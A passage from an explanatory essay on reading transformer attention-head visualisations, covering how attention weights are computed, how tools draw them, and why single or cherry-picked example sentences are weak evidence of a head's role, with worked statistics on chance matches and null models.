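# Interpreting attention head visualisations and the problem of cherry-picked examples

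## What an attention map shows

An attention map is a picture of the numbers that an attention head, one component of a language model, computes on a given text. For each word, the head divides a total of 1 among the words it can draw information from. A large share appears as a dark square or a heavy line between two words. Researchers use these maps to argue that a head tracks some relation in language, such as the link between verbs and their subjects. Judging such a claim requires knowing how the head computes the numbers.

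These models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation, and it has since become the standard design for large language models.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are often whole words or pieces of words. For example, "talked" may become "talk" and "ed" (*Transformers*, MIT lecture notes, 2024). An attention map therefore links tokens, and anyone who wants a map between words has to merge the pieces. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), a study of Google's 2018 model BERT, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues had to do this for about 8% of the words in their data. They added up the weights going to the pieces of a split word and averaged the weights coming from them, so that the weights from each word still summed to 1.

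The model turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original transformer), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward step, which works on each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the usual depth as 12 to 96 layers or more. By a deep layer, the vector at the position of "dog" already contains information from other words, though the attention map still labels it only "dog".

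Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all, and the larger one has 24 layers of 16. As Vig (2019) pointed out in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, the larger BERT therefore produces 384 different attention maps for a single sentence.

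### One head, step by step

As an example, we follow a single head as it updates the vector at "chased" in the sentence "The tired dog chased the ball", treating each word as one token. We assume for now that the head can draw only on "chased" and the words before it.

Call the vector at position $i$ $x_i$. The head multiplies the vectors by three matrices that training has fixed:

$$q_i = x_iW^Q, \qquad k_j = x_jW^K, \qquad v_j = x_jW^V$$

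The results are the query, key and value vectors. The query belongs to the attending token, which is the token the head is updating, here "chased". Each token the head can draw from is a possible attended token and has a key and a value. The head compares each key with the query and combines the values into its output.

The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. The head then divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the query and key vectors, to get a score:

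$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division keeps the scores small enough for training to progress. Vaswani and colleagues noted that if the entries of both vectors are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. With their $d_k$ of 64, typical dot products would be around 8 in size, and scores that large would push the next step into a region where training barely makes progress.

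That next step, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}$$

The denominator sums over all the tokens that the head can draw from, so the weights from each attending token add up to 1. To show the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose the scores from "chased" are 0 for "The", 1 for "tired", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "chased" itself.

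| Attended token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| tired | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 |
| chased | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Total | | 24.81 | 1.00 |

A score two points higher than that of "tired" gives "dog" more than seven times the weight. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, so adding 5 to all four scores would leave the weights unchanged. Every available token gets a weight above zero, so some attention from "chased" to "The" is not a finding about the head. The weights must sum to 1 even where a head has nothing useful to draw on, so much of the total often goes to an attention sink, a token that receives a great deal of attention but contributes little to the output. Clark and colleagues argued in 2019 that this happens with the separator token that BERT's input format places at the end of a text.

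Finally the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$$

For "chased", the sum is 0.04 times the value at "The", plus 0.11 times the value at "tired", 0.81 times the value at "dog" and 0.04 times its own value. A fourth matrix, $W^O$, converts the sum back to the length of the original vector. The model then adds the result, along with those of the layer's other heads, to the vector already at the position of "chased".

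So the word "attention" names a set of mixing proportions. To say that "chased" attends to "dog" is to say that the value at "dog" makes up most of the mixture. (Whether the mixture then makes any difference to the model's final output is a separate question.)

### Where a head attends and what it writes

The four matrices fall into two pairs. $W^Q$ and $W^K$ determine the attention weights, and $W^V$ and $W^O$ determine what the head writes into the attending position given those weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the pairs the QK circuit and the OV circuit, and the names are still in use. They described a head's basic action as moving information from one token's position to another's, and argued that where the head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes and how it writes it.

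"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to show that the separation between where a head attends and what information it moves is more than a notational convenience. The model is run once to record all the attention weights, then run again with the weights fixed at those values. In the paper's simplified models, which have attention layers but no feedforward layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax, the only nonlinear step, is no longer computed.

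An attention map shows the output of a head's QK circuit and nothing from its OV circuit. Three heads could therefore have identical maps of a sentence, each with a weight of 0.81 from "chased" to "dog", but write different information. One might write that the subject is singular, another that it is an animal, and the third something about the start of the sentence that an earlier layer had stored at the "dog" position.

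### The same row as a grid and as lines

The oldest way to draw the weights is a grid, or heatmap, with one row for each attending token and one column for each attended token. The row for "chased" looks like this, with a darker shade in place of each larger number:

| | The | tired | dog | chased | the | ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.04 | | |

An attention map can also be drawn with lines. Vig's tool BertViz repeats the sentence in two columns, with the attending tokens on the left and the attended tokens on the right. A heavier line between two tokens means a larger weight, and different colours stand for different heads. The row above becomes one heavy line from "chased" to "dog", a faint line to "tired", and two more that a reader may not see at all. Clark and colleagues warned that some weights in their own figures were too low for the lines to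 be visible.

Line drawings work well for short sentences but soon become cluttered as sentences get longer. *AttentionViz* (2023), which describes a later tool of the same name, reports that drawing all the weights at once for models that process images often produced pictures too crowded to read. Most displays therefore let the user hide part of the map, but this can change how the rest looks. In the tool's sentence display, where opacity represents weight, users can switch off individual tokens, and the tool then rescales the remaining lines. In the invented example, switching off "dog" changes the weights for "The", "tired" and "chased" to 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The faint line to "tired" becomes the strongest in the picture, although the head itself has not changed.

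Neither form works well for long texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from the AI company Anthropic, prints the text as running prose and colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any position, including its own. "Chased" would take the colour for 0.81, and hovering over it would show which token received that weight. This makes it practical to browse a head's behaviour across many passages, but it hides most of each row until the user requests it.

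### Which way attention can run

The cells under "the" and "ball" are blank because the model is a decoder, in which a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In an encoder such as BERT, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026 draft) classes GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral as decoders and explains that they are restricted in this way because they generate text from left to right, before the later words exist. The model enforces the rule by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. This leaves the upper right triangle of the grid empty, and the first token always gives itself a weight of 1 because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

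In a GPT-type model, "chased" can attend back to its subject, "dog", but not ahead to its object, "ball". A head in such a model may still link verbs with their objects, but the link will appear in the row for "ball", as attention back to the verb. In a BERT-type model, "chased" can attend in both directions, so the total weight is split among more tokens. If the second "the" has a score of 0 and "ball" a score of 2 (again invented), and the other scores stay the same, the weight on "dog" falls from 0.81 to 0.61 and "ball" gets 0.22. The query at "chased" and the key at "dog" match as well as before, but the weight on "dog" also depends on the scores of the other tokens.

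Under the left-to-right rule, a decoder's attention row for a word can't depend on later words, even when they determine what the word means. In Jurafsky and Martin's example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if the last word is "wide", "it" means the road. The words up to and including "it" are the same in both sentences, so every decoder head produces the same row for "it". An encoder also uses the last word, so its rows for "it" can differ.

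In a GPT-type model, a word's row in the attention map can include its subject only if the subject comes first, as it usually does in English. In GUM, a grammatically annotated collection of English sentences, 97% of the 13,454 nominal subjects come before the word they belong to, at an average distance of about 2.6 words, according to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*. The exceptions include sentences like "There is a ghost in the room", where the annotation treats "ghost" as the subject. The row for "is" cannot include "ghost" because it comes later in the sentence.

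### Grammatical relations and animacy

Claims about attention heads usually use terms from dependency grammar, which describes a sentence as a set of labelled links between pairs of words. Each link connects a dependent to its governor. (Linguists also call the governor the "head", which is unrelated to attention heads.) The Universal Dependencies project maintains a common set of labels for many languages. Collections of sentences annotated in this way are called treebanks.

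Three labels matter most here. Universal Dependencies' *nsubj* page defines a nominal subject, or nsubj, as the noun or pronoun that is the grammatical subject of a clause and usually the doer of the action, like "Clinton" in "Clinton defeated Dole". In the passive "Dole was defeated by Clinton", the subject is "Dole", who is not the doer, and the scheme recommends a separate label, nsubj:pass. The word that a subject depends on is not always a verb. In "The car is red", "car" depends on "red", so a line from "is" to "car" would match no nsubj link, even though traditional grammar treats "car" as the subject of "is". The direct object is the noun the verb acts on. Older work, including that of Clark and colleagues, labels it dobj, while the current version of Universal Dependencies uses obj. An adjectival modifier, or amod, is defined on Universal Dependencies' *amod* page as an adjective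 or adjectival phrase that modifies a noun or pronoun, like "large" in "large house".

Animacy is a property of what a noun refers to. People and animals are animate, while balls and roads are not. The chicken sentences depend on this distinction, since a chicken can be tired and a road can't. None of the three labels marks animacy. In "The ball hit the dog", for example, the subject is inanimate and the object is animate. Someone who says that a head makes verbs attend to their animate subjects is therefore making one claim about grammar and another about meaning, and we can check only the first with a treebank that has only dependency labels.

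In "The tired dog chased the ball", "dog" is the nominal subject (nsubj) of "chased" and "ball" is its direct object. "Tired" is an adjectival modifier (amod) of "dog", just as "red" modifies "meat" in "Sam eats red meat", an example from an archived version of Universal Dependencies' *amod* page. The line from "chased" to "dog" in the invented map therefore matches a dependency relation. The fainter line from "chased" to "tired" doesn't, because the two words are connected only through "dog". The softmax isn't restricted to dependency relations and will put weight on "tired" whenever the query and the key match. If a real head's map showed a heavy line there, "the verb attends to its adjective" would describe the picture fairly, but the grammar of the sentence contains no such relation between the two words.

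## Claims made from single sentences

Researchers have used attention maps as evidence about grammar since the first transformer. Vaswani and colleagues closed their 2017 paper with an appendix of such maps, all from layer 5 of a 6-layer translation model. Many later claims about attention heads take the same form, with a sentence, a map of the head's attention over it, and a caption describing what the head is doing.

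### The maps in the first transformer paper

The appendix opens with the attention weights from a single word, "making", with a different colour for each head. According to the caption, many heads attend to a distant dependency of the verb, completing the phrase "making...more difficult". These are encoder heads, so they can attend to later words.

The next picture shows two heads described in the caption as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun or similar word refers to. It shows all the weights of one head and, below them, both heads' weights from the word "its" alone. Vaswani and colleagues noted that the attention from this word is very sharp, so nearly all of it goes to a few words. The last picture gives two examples, from two different heads, of behaviour that "seems related to the structure of the sentence". Its caption ends with the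 firmer claim that "the heads clearly learned to perform different tasks."

The captions are hedged about grammar ("apparently", "seems") but not about specialisation, and the body of the paper has the same mixture. I think the firmer claim is easier to defend, at least in part, because two different maps of one sentence do show that two heads behaved differently on it. Calling the difference a "task" claims more, since a head would perform a task on other sentences too. Vaswani and colleagues did not report how they chose the sentences, how many maps they looked at (the encoder of their base model alone has 48 heads) or how often these heads did something else.

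The paper presented these findings as a possible side benefit of an architecture built for translation, and it relies little on the pictures. Retellings have been less careful. AlgoDaily's *Interpretability*, a lesson on a site for programmers, lists the same findings under the heading "Heads Learn Linguistic Jobs" and calls the heads "relation detectors".

### The animal and the street

Google's blog post announcing the architecture, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), contains better evidence. It compares two English sentences about an animal and a street. Like the chicken sentences in the previous section, they differ only in the last word, which determines whether "it" refers to the animal or the street. The two nouns have different genders in French, so a correct French translation needs a different pronoun in each case, and the choice of pronoun shows which noun the model linked to "it".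 The transformer translated both sentences correctly, which Google Translate did not do at the time.

Uszkoreit then showed the weights from "it" in one of the eight heads, between the fifth and sixth layers. The head gave more weight to "animal" in one sentence and to "street" in the other. He wrote that the model had clearly identified the two candidate nouns and that the amount of attention "reflects its choice".

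The pair is stronger evidence than either sentence alone because "it" and both nouns are in the same positions in each. A head that always attended a certain number of words back would give more attention to the same noun both times. This one didn't, so the last word must have affected where it attended.

An example earlier in the same post lacks this control. The sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the..." can end in "road" or "river", and the reader needs the ending to know which kind of bank is meant. Uszkoreit reported that the translation model attends from "bank" to "river", but not what it does when the sentence ends in "road". If "bank" attends just as strongly to "road", the attention to "river" is much less interesting.

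Even in the animal and street example, the post shows only one head on one pair of sentences. The head may not do the same with other nouns, or with a pronoun several sentences away from what it refers to. It may also respond to a loose association between the last word and one of the nouns rather than resolve the reference.

By the fifth layer, earlier heads have had several chances to carry information from the last word to "it". The model may already have linked "it" to a noun before this head runs, in which case the map shows a trace of that link rather than the step that produced it. The correct translations show that the model arrived at the right noun, but not that it needed this head to get there.

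### Tools that made the pictures easy

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, wrote a tool for drawing attention maps in 2017 as part of Tensor2Tensor, Google's publicly released software library. The tool overlaid the patterns of several heads in a layer. Vig adapted it for BERT and GPT-2 in BertViz and added two more displays.

One of Vig's displays shows a thumbnail of every head in the model at once, so a user can search the larger BERT's 384 maps by shape. In his example, a user who wants to know how BERT compares two sentences looks for thumbnails with a cross-hatched pattern, because those heads connect words in one sentence with words in the other. The other display shows the query and key vectors that produce the weights. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose weights fall off with distance, and found that the query vectors were nearly the same for every token except the first.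 He concluded that this head's weights depend very little on the content of the text, which he could not have learned from the map alone.

A single map is also weaker evidence when it was found by searching through 384 of them. If someone looks through them all for a heavy line from a verb to its subject and finds one, that is partly because they searched so many. Vig illustrated three GPT-2 heads, one that picks out list items, one for verbs and one for acronyms, with one text each. He adds in the caption that he observed similar patterns in these heads for other inputs, but the caption doesn't include the number of inputs or failures.

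Vig's most informative example is again a pair. He gave GPT-2 "The doctor asked the nurse a question", followed by either "She" or "He", and let it continue. The continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" was the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". As with the animal and the street, changing one word changed both the attention map and the output. Vig concluded only that the model may encode gender bias, which seems about right for one pair. Swapping the two occupations would have been an easy next test.

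### One head, one job

Teaching material tends to make much stronger claims. In ApX Machine Learning's *Analyzing attention heads*, one head links "jumps" to its subject "fox", while another links words with related meanings. Codefinity uses the sentence "The cat, which was hungry, chased the mouse" and suggests that one head might focus on "cat" and "chased" and another on the clause in between. Both offer these as illustrations of what heads might do. The *Multi-Head Attention Dashboard* states without qualification that its first head "specializes in connecting subjects with their verbs", and it gives each of its eight heads a speciality.

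Some of the pictures don't come from a trained model. *Eight heads, eight readings* displays eight maps of "the cat sat on the mat" and says they come from random numbers. It then says that in a trained model "one head learns subject–verb, another learns nearest-adjective", and sums this up as "one head = one relationship". The sentence has no adjective, so even maps from a trained model could not have shown the second relationship. Understanding Data's *Attention head fingerprints* also uses invented patterns and says so. It gives heads safer roles, such as attending to the previous token, and warns that a single heatmap is a misleading place to stop, mainly because a reader may conclude that all heads are alike.

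The most careful of these pages is the University of New Mexico's *How context enters* (2026), which uses real weights from the smaller BERT. Its makers disclose that they searched the 144 heads for those in which particular word pairs gave the "strongest, most interpretable" signals. They also decided against labelling one head "verb→object". In their sentence, "Mary told Jane that she would be late", the object of "told" is also the next word, and on closer inspection they judged that the head was following word order. They tell readers that it takes many sentences to distinguish a head that follows word order from one that links verbs to objects.

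### Four claims from one picture

Consider again the invented map in which "chased" gives 0.81 of its attention to "dog". Someone looking at it could make any of four claims:

1. The head did this here: in this sentence, most of the weight from "chased" went to "dog".
2. The head does this generally: in most sentences, verbs attend to their subjects.
3. The head does only this: linking verbs to subjects accounts for all of its behaviour.
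4. The model uses it: what the head carries from the subject to the verb affects the model's output.

A single attention map supports only a claim about the sentence it was made from. It fully supports that claim because it records the attention weights. In this example, the map shows attention to "dog", which is both the subject and the nearest noun, so saying that the head attends to "the subject" is an interpretation.

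The map is a single favourable case for the claim about what the head does generally, and its weight as evidence depends on how many unfavourable cases there are. A single map is much better at refuting such claims. If the verb in the next sentence gives almost no attention to its subject, the head doesn't always attend from verbs to subjects, and one clear example of unrelated behaviour shows that this isn't the only thing it does. Finding that example usually means looking at quite different text, because a map of a short sentence about a dog doesn't show what the head does with a list of dates or a page of computer code.

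An attention map cannot show whether the model uses a link between two words. A head could link verbs to subjects in nearly every sentence without the rest of the model using the result, or it could do so rarely but have a large effect when it does.

*Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, a 2019 survey by Belinkov and Glass, discussed a case, involving a classifier rather than attention maps, where a model contained information it did not seem to use. Vanmassenhove and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to read the tense of a sentence from a translation model's internal vectors, and it succeeded about 90% of the time. The model's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time, so some of the tense information in the vectors had apparently not reached the output. Belinkov and Glass observed that most such work measures correlation, and that a measure of causation may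 be lacking.

Researchers now usually measure what a head does by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the move from visualisation to intervention as a paradigm shift. *Attention weight is not information flow* (2026), a blog post about a small experimental model, argues more bluntly that nobody should believe a sentence like "head 7 is the lookup head" unless a causal test supports it.

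### Why look at maps at all

People who defend looking at attention maps argue that someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can count it. They mostly don't claim that a map proves anything general. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells, for example, was qualitative, and medical researchers began counting white blood cells many decades later. On this view, a picture of a head attending from verbs to subjects is a reason to count how often the head does this.

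Attention maps can also reveal behaviour that a summary score gives no reason to suspect. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and one standard score for them counts only exact repeats. Using HeadVis, Luger and colleagues found an induction head attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", a match by rhyme that the score does not count.

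I find this defence convincing, but it covers only the use of maps as a starting point. Published maps often have no count behind them. Belinkov and Glass called visualisation a valuable tool but noted that it is difficult to evaluate and that researchers often offer only qualitative examples. They knew of a few exceptions in which people rated the pictures, for instance by saying which of two methods they trusted more. Such ratings measure whether a picture persuades people, which a misleading picture can also do. Belinkov and Glass welcomed the new open-source tools but left open how useful the visualisations would be.

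A year later, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology* and made the complaint more sharply. They wrote that many papers came with attention visualisations, but that the analysis was typically qualitative, "often with cherry-picked examples", and that readers should not take it as definitive evidence. Cherry-picking here means showing examples because they fit a claim, without saying how they were chosen or how often others fail to fit. A researcher can do this without intending to mislead, by browsing a few hundred maps and printing the clearest, which is the natural one to print. Disclosing the search, as the University of New Mexico does, tells readers where the example came from but not how typical it is.

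The survey by Rogers and colleagues notes that Jawahar and colleagues (2019) briefly illustrated a whole dependency tree taken directly from BERT's attention weights, with no quantitative evaluation. However, it also cites Htut and colleagues (2019), who tried to extract full trees from BERT's heads and could not, even when they supplied the correct root of each tree.

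## Why one matching sentence is weak evidence

In an invented example, a researcher draws BERT's attention maps for "The tired dog chased the ball" and two heads stand out. Nearly all the weight from "chased" goes to "dog" in head A and to "tired" in head B. The obvious captions are that a verb attends to its animate subject in head A and to an adjective in head B.

Each caption implies a rule for finding the attended word in other sentences, but several rules pick out the same word here. "Dog" is the grammatical subject of "chased", the agent (the person or animal that deliberately performs the action), the only animate noun, the nearest noun to the left of the verb and the word immediately before the verb. A head following any of these five rules would produce the same heavy line. Similarly, "tired" is both the adjective that describes the subject and the word two places back.

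The maps rule out a head that always attends to the next word or to the verb's object, because such a head would not have produced either line. But head A's map gives no reason to prefer one of the five rules to another, because all five predict it equally well. Someone who thought "previous word" was twice as likely as "subject" before seeing the map should still think so afterwards. Positional rules are also plausible. When Clark and colleagues averaged attention over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia, four of BERT's 144 heads gave more than half of their attention to the previous token, and five gave more than half to the next one.

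### Sentences that separate the rules

Testing the captions requires sentences for which the rules predict different words. The table below applies each rule by hand to the original sentence and nine others. It shows what a head would do if it followed each rule, and contains no measurements from real heads. The attending verb is in bold. A dagger (†) marks a word that comes after the verb, which a GPT-type model cannot attend to from the verb's position. A dash means that no word in the sentence fits the rule.

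| Sentence type | Sentence | Subject | Agent | Nearest animate noun | Nearest noun to the left | Previous word | Subject's adjective | Two words back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The tired dog **chased** the ball | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | tired | tired |
| Inanimate subject | The ball **hit** the dog | ball | – | dog† | ball | ball | – | The |
| Intervening noun | The dog near the boxes **barked** | dog | dog | dog | boxes | boxes | – | the |
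| Passive | The ball was **chased** by the dog | ball | dog† | dog† | ball | was | – | ball |
| Object relative clause | The dog that the cat chased **barked** | dog | dog | cat | cat | chased | – | cat |
| Intervening adverb | The tired dog slowly **chased** the ball | dog | dog | dog | dog | slowly | tired | dog |
| Imperative | Now **chase** the dog | – | – | dog† | – | Now | – | – |
| Weather verb | It **rained** | It | – | – | – | It | – | – |
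| No adjective | The dog **chased** the ball | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | – | The |
| Adjective after the verb | The dog **arrived** tired | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | tired† | The |

Some of these sentences distinguish the rules much better than others. All five rules for head A still predict "dog" when the adjective is dropped, and they would also agree on a hundred more sentences like "The dog chased the ball". Together, the relative clause and the passive separate all five. In that order, the subject rule predicts "dog" and "ball", the agent rule "dog" both times, the animacy rule "cat" and "dog", the nearest-noun rule "cat" and "ball", and the previous-word rule "chased" and "was". In a GPT-type model, the agent and animacy rules have no visible target in the passive, but they still differ on the relative clause.

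The row of the map that the researcher reads also matters. In "The dog that the cat chased barked", the row for "barked" distinguishes attention to the subject ("dog") from attention to the nearest noun ("cat"). In the row for "chased", all five rules predict "cat", so that row is no more informative than the original sentence.

A proposed rule can also be tested on words for which it finds no match. The head must still put its attention somewhere, often on an attention sink. Clark and colleagues described a BERT head in which direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator token. In "Now chase the dog", "chase" has no stated subject, so a heavy line from "chase" to "Now" would count against the rule that verbs attend to their subjects and in favour of the rule that each word attends to the previous one.

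The adverb is the best test for head B. If the head follows the adjective rule, "chased" will still attend to "tired", but if the head attends to the word two places back, "chased" will attend to "dog".

Even a head that matched the subject column in every row could be following some other rule. "Attend to the first noun in the sentence" gives the same answer as the subject rule in every row except the imperative and "It rained", and in a GPT-type model only "It rained" separates them. A sentence like "In the park the dog barked" would be a better test, because its first noun is "park" but its subject is "dog". A table like this one can eliminate only the rules that someone thought to include, and there are always others it doesn't test.

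Grammar and position overlap in real text as well. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) assigned roles to the heads of four versions of BERT, each fine-tuned for a different task. On average, 70.9% of the heads that qualified as syntactic also qualified as local, meaning they favour nearby tokens. Heads for nominal subjects overlapped heavily with heads that attend to the next token, and heads for direct objects with heads that attend to the previous token. The researchers attributed this to the fact that grammatically linked words are often close together. Corpus studies therefore compare a head's accuracy with a positional baseline, and other researchers construct sentences in which the grammatically linked word is not in its usual position.

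### Choosing one head from 144

The example does not yet account for how the researcher found heads A and B. A search through all 144 heads of the smaller BERT can find a match by chance, and the likelihood of this depends on the number of sentences.

Suppose that no head tracked anything, and that in each sentence the verb's attention in each head went independently to one of 8 tokens at random (the six words of the example plus the two special tokens that BERT's input format adds). Each head would then have a 1 in 8 chance of matching the subject. On average, 18 of the 144 heads would match. The chance that none would is $(7/8)^{144}$, or about 4 in a billion, so the researcher would almost certainly find a "subject head".

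Requiring the same head to succeed in several sentences makes luck much less likely. For $n$ sentences, the chance that at least one head picks the subject every time is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{8^n}\right)^{144}$$

| Sentences | Chance for one given head | Expected number of heads that succeed in all | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 18 | almost 100% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.3 | 90% |
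| 3 | 0.2% | 0.28 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.035 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.004 | 0.4% |

A larger search makes a chance match much more likely. With the 384 heads of the larger BERT, the probability for three sentences rises from 25% to 53%. The researcher may also have been willing to report a head for objects, adjectives or some other relation. If the researcher would have reported any of ten relations, each with its own target word, the probability for five sentences rises from 0.4% to about 4%.

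The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of tests. With 144 heads, the conventional threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00035. The probability of four successes in a row for any given head is 0.00024, which is below that threshold. A handful of sentences is therefore enough, but only if real heads behave like the random ones.

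### Why real heads need a different comparison

A null model describes what heads would do if the claim about them were false, and random pointing is a poor null model for a trained transformer. Suppose the subject comes immediately before the verb in all five of the researcher's sentences. A head that always attends to the previous token will then pick out the subject all five times, and BERT has a few heads that nearly do this. The chance of finding an apparent subject head is therefore nearly 100% rather than 0.4%, and adding more sentences of the same type doesn't reduce it.

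Other features of real heads make a lucky match less likely. Clark and colleagues found that heads in the same layer often behave alike, so 144 heads provide fewer than 144 independent chances of a match. They also found that more than half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separator tokens, which leaves less for any word. The figures in the table therefore don't estimate how often a match would occur by luck in BERT itself.

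A better null model keeps some of a head's real behaviour and removes only the relation being tested. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, built one for protein models, which read amino acids as a language model reads tokens. They first considered a model with random weights, but it never produced an attention weight above 0.3, the level they counted as high. They instead shuffled the real model's attention weights from each token. For example, a row of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.0 might become 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Each shuffled row still sums to 1 and is just as concentrated, but the weights now fall on arbitrary positions.

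For each of the 20 common amino acids, they then looked for the head that gave it the most attention. The best head for proline gave that amino acid 98.3% of its attention, compared with 7.6% for the best head after shuffling. For glutamine, the best real head reached 7.1% and the best shuffled head 9.2%. Yet the glutamine result had passed a Bonferroni-corrected significance test, because the test compared 7.1% with glutamine's 3.8% frequency in the data. When a researcher picks the highest of 144 heads, that head will exceed the background rate even in shuffled data.

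Shuffling would not show whether head A tracks the subject or just the previous word, though. It destroys positional patterns, so a previous-word head would outscore the shuffled version as easily as a true subject head would. A better null would preserve those patterns. The researcher could record how often the head attends one, two or three places back in ordinary text, then use those frequencies alone to calculate how often it would hit the subject in the test sentences. Attention sinks also need separate treatment. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) shuffles the weights in a single attention row but leaves out the first token, because it is a known sink, and the attending token itself.

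### Four kinds of selection

A match can look more impressive than it is because researchers choose not only the head but also the sentence, the label and the results they report.

If a head picks one of 8 tokens at random in each sentence, and a researcher tries 20 sentences, there is a 93% chance that it picks the subject at least once. The choice of sentence can matter even without such a search. Authors want an example that is short, familiar and easy to draw, and in English such a sentence often has an animate subject immediately before an active verb. The rules for head A coincide in sentences like this, so choosing one for readability can hide the difference between the rules.

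Choosing the best head misleads readers less when they know about the choice, because they can allow for it. Clark and colleagues say they picked the best head for each relation after trying both directions, from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent, which made 288 candidates per relation. They also warn that their pictures show relations on which heads do particularly well.

Choosing the label after seeing the map is harder to correct for. One heavy line fits at least five descriptions, so one of them is bound to sound interesting, and "verbs attend to their animate subjects" sounds better than "this head attends to the previous word". How plausible a label sounds is a weak test of whether it is correct. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after its experiments had perturbed the input.

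A label can be wrong even when the pattern behind it is real. Balogh (2026), in *The Anxiety of Influence*, searched GPT-2 small's 144 heads for ones that detect whether a word has already appeared in the text. Four stood out, and all passed Bonferroni-corrected tests. In one, attention from a repeated word to its first occurrence was 51 times as strong as attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position. The head also falsely flagged new words as repeats more often as the number of different words in the text grew, which fitted his theory almost perfectly.

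In that experiment, however, texts with more distinct words were also longer. When Balogh fixed the length at 200 tokens, both the head and the ordinary heads he used for comparison responded to new words 100% of the time, even when the text contained only five different words. The head was attending to the earlier text in general, including repeated words, so he withdrew the label. No correction for multiple tests would have caught this error, because the pattern was not a fluke. Finding it required a new experiment in which the two explanations predicted different results.

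In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) formally define cherry-picking for explanations of individual decisions, such as what a rejected applicant would have had to change to get a loan. Under their definition, someone first fixes a way of ranking the possible explanations, and showing any but the top-ranked one is cherry-picking. Someone can evade this definition by looking at the explanations before choosing the ranking. In their example, a lender wants to hide that gender affected the decision. Ranking by the number of features changed puts an explanation involving gender first, but ranking by distance, also a standard method, puts one without it first. They found that even an auditor with full access to the procedure often could not detect the cherry-picking afterwards. Attention maps usually come with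 no stated ranking, so an auditor would have even less to check.

The last kind of selection happens at publication. A paper that illustrates three heads may come from a project that looked for thirty relations, and a reader who sees only the successes cannot work out how surprising they are. An analysis also has many settings, and a researcher can try several combinations and report one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much the choice of settings could affect claims about circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. He analysed one behaviour of GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work. Among the 7,561 analyses that produced a claim, pairs disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late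 ones.

Part of that disagreement comes from how he sorted circuits into claims. When he considered only the layers and compared circuits of the same size, the figure fell to 27%. His study also covers only one task in one small model. Even so, a researcher who wanted the behaviour to be in the early layers, or in the late ones, could have chosen from many defensible analyses.

Researchers can sometimes account for such choices in the test itself. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads of the model Gemma 4 31B, selected by ablation, were all among the top 38 of 192 on a score for copying text. A random ranking would produce this result with a probability of 0.0013. When the paper allowed for the possibility of using either of two other scores, or a cut-off other than 38, the probability rose to 0.0133. The result is still significant at the usual threshold, but the probability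 of getting it by chance is about ten times higher.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis begins. It argues that a statement such as "this head is an induction head" does not, on its own, let a sceptical reader distinguish a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the claim can fail, and the researcher can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

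### Testing whether a head has a role

The method of Pande and colleagues is a formal test for assigning roles to heads. For each role, they define a "sieve", the set of tokens that a head with that role should attend to. The sieve of a subject role at "chased" contains just "dog". They then compute a score for how strongly the head favours the sieve:

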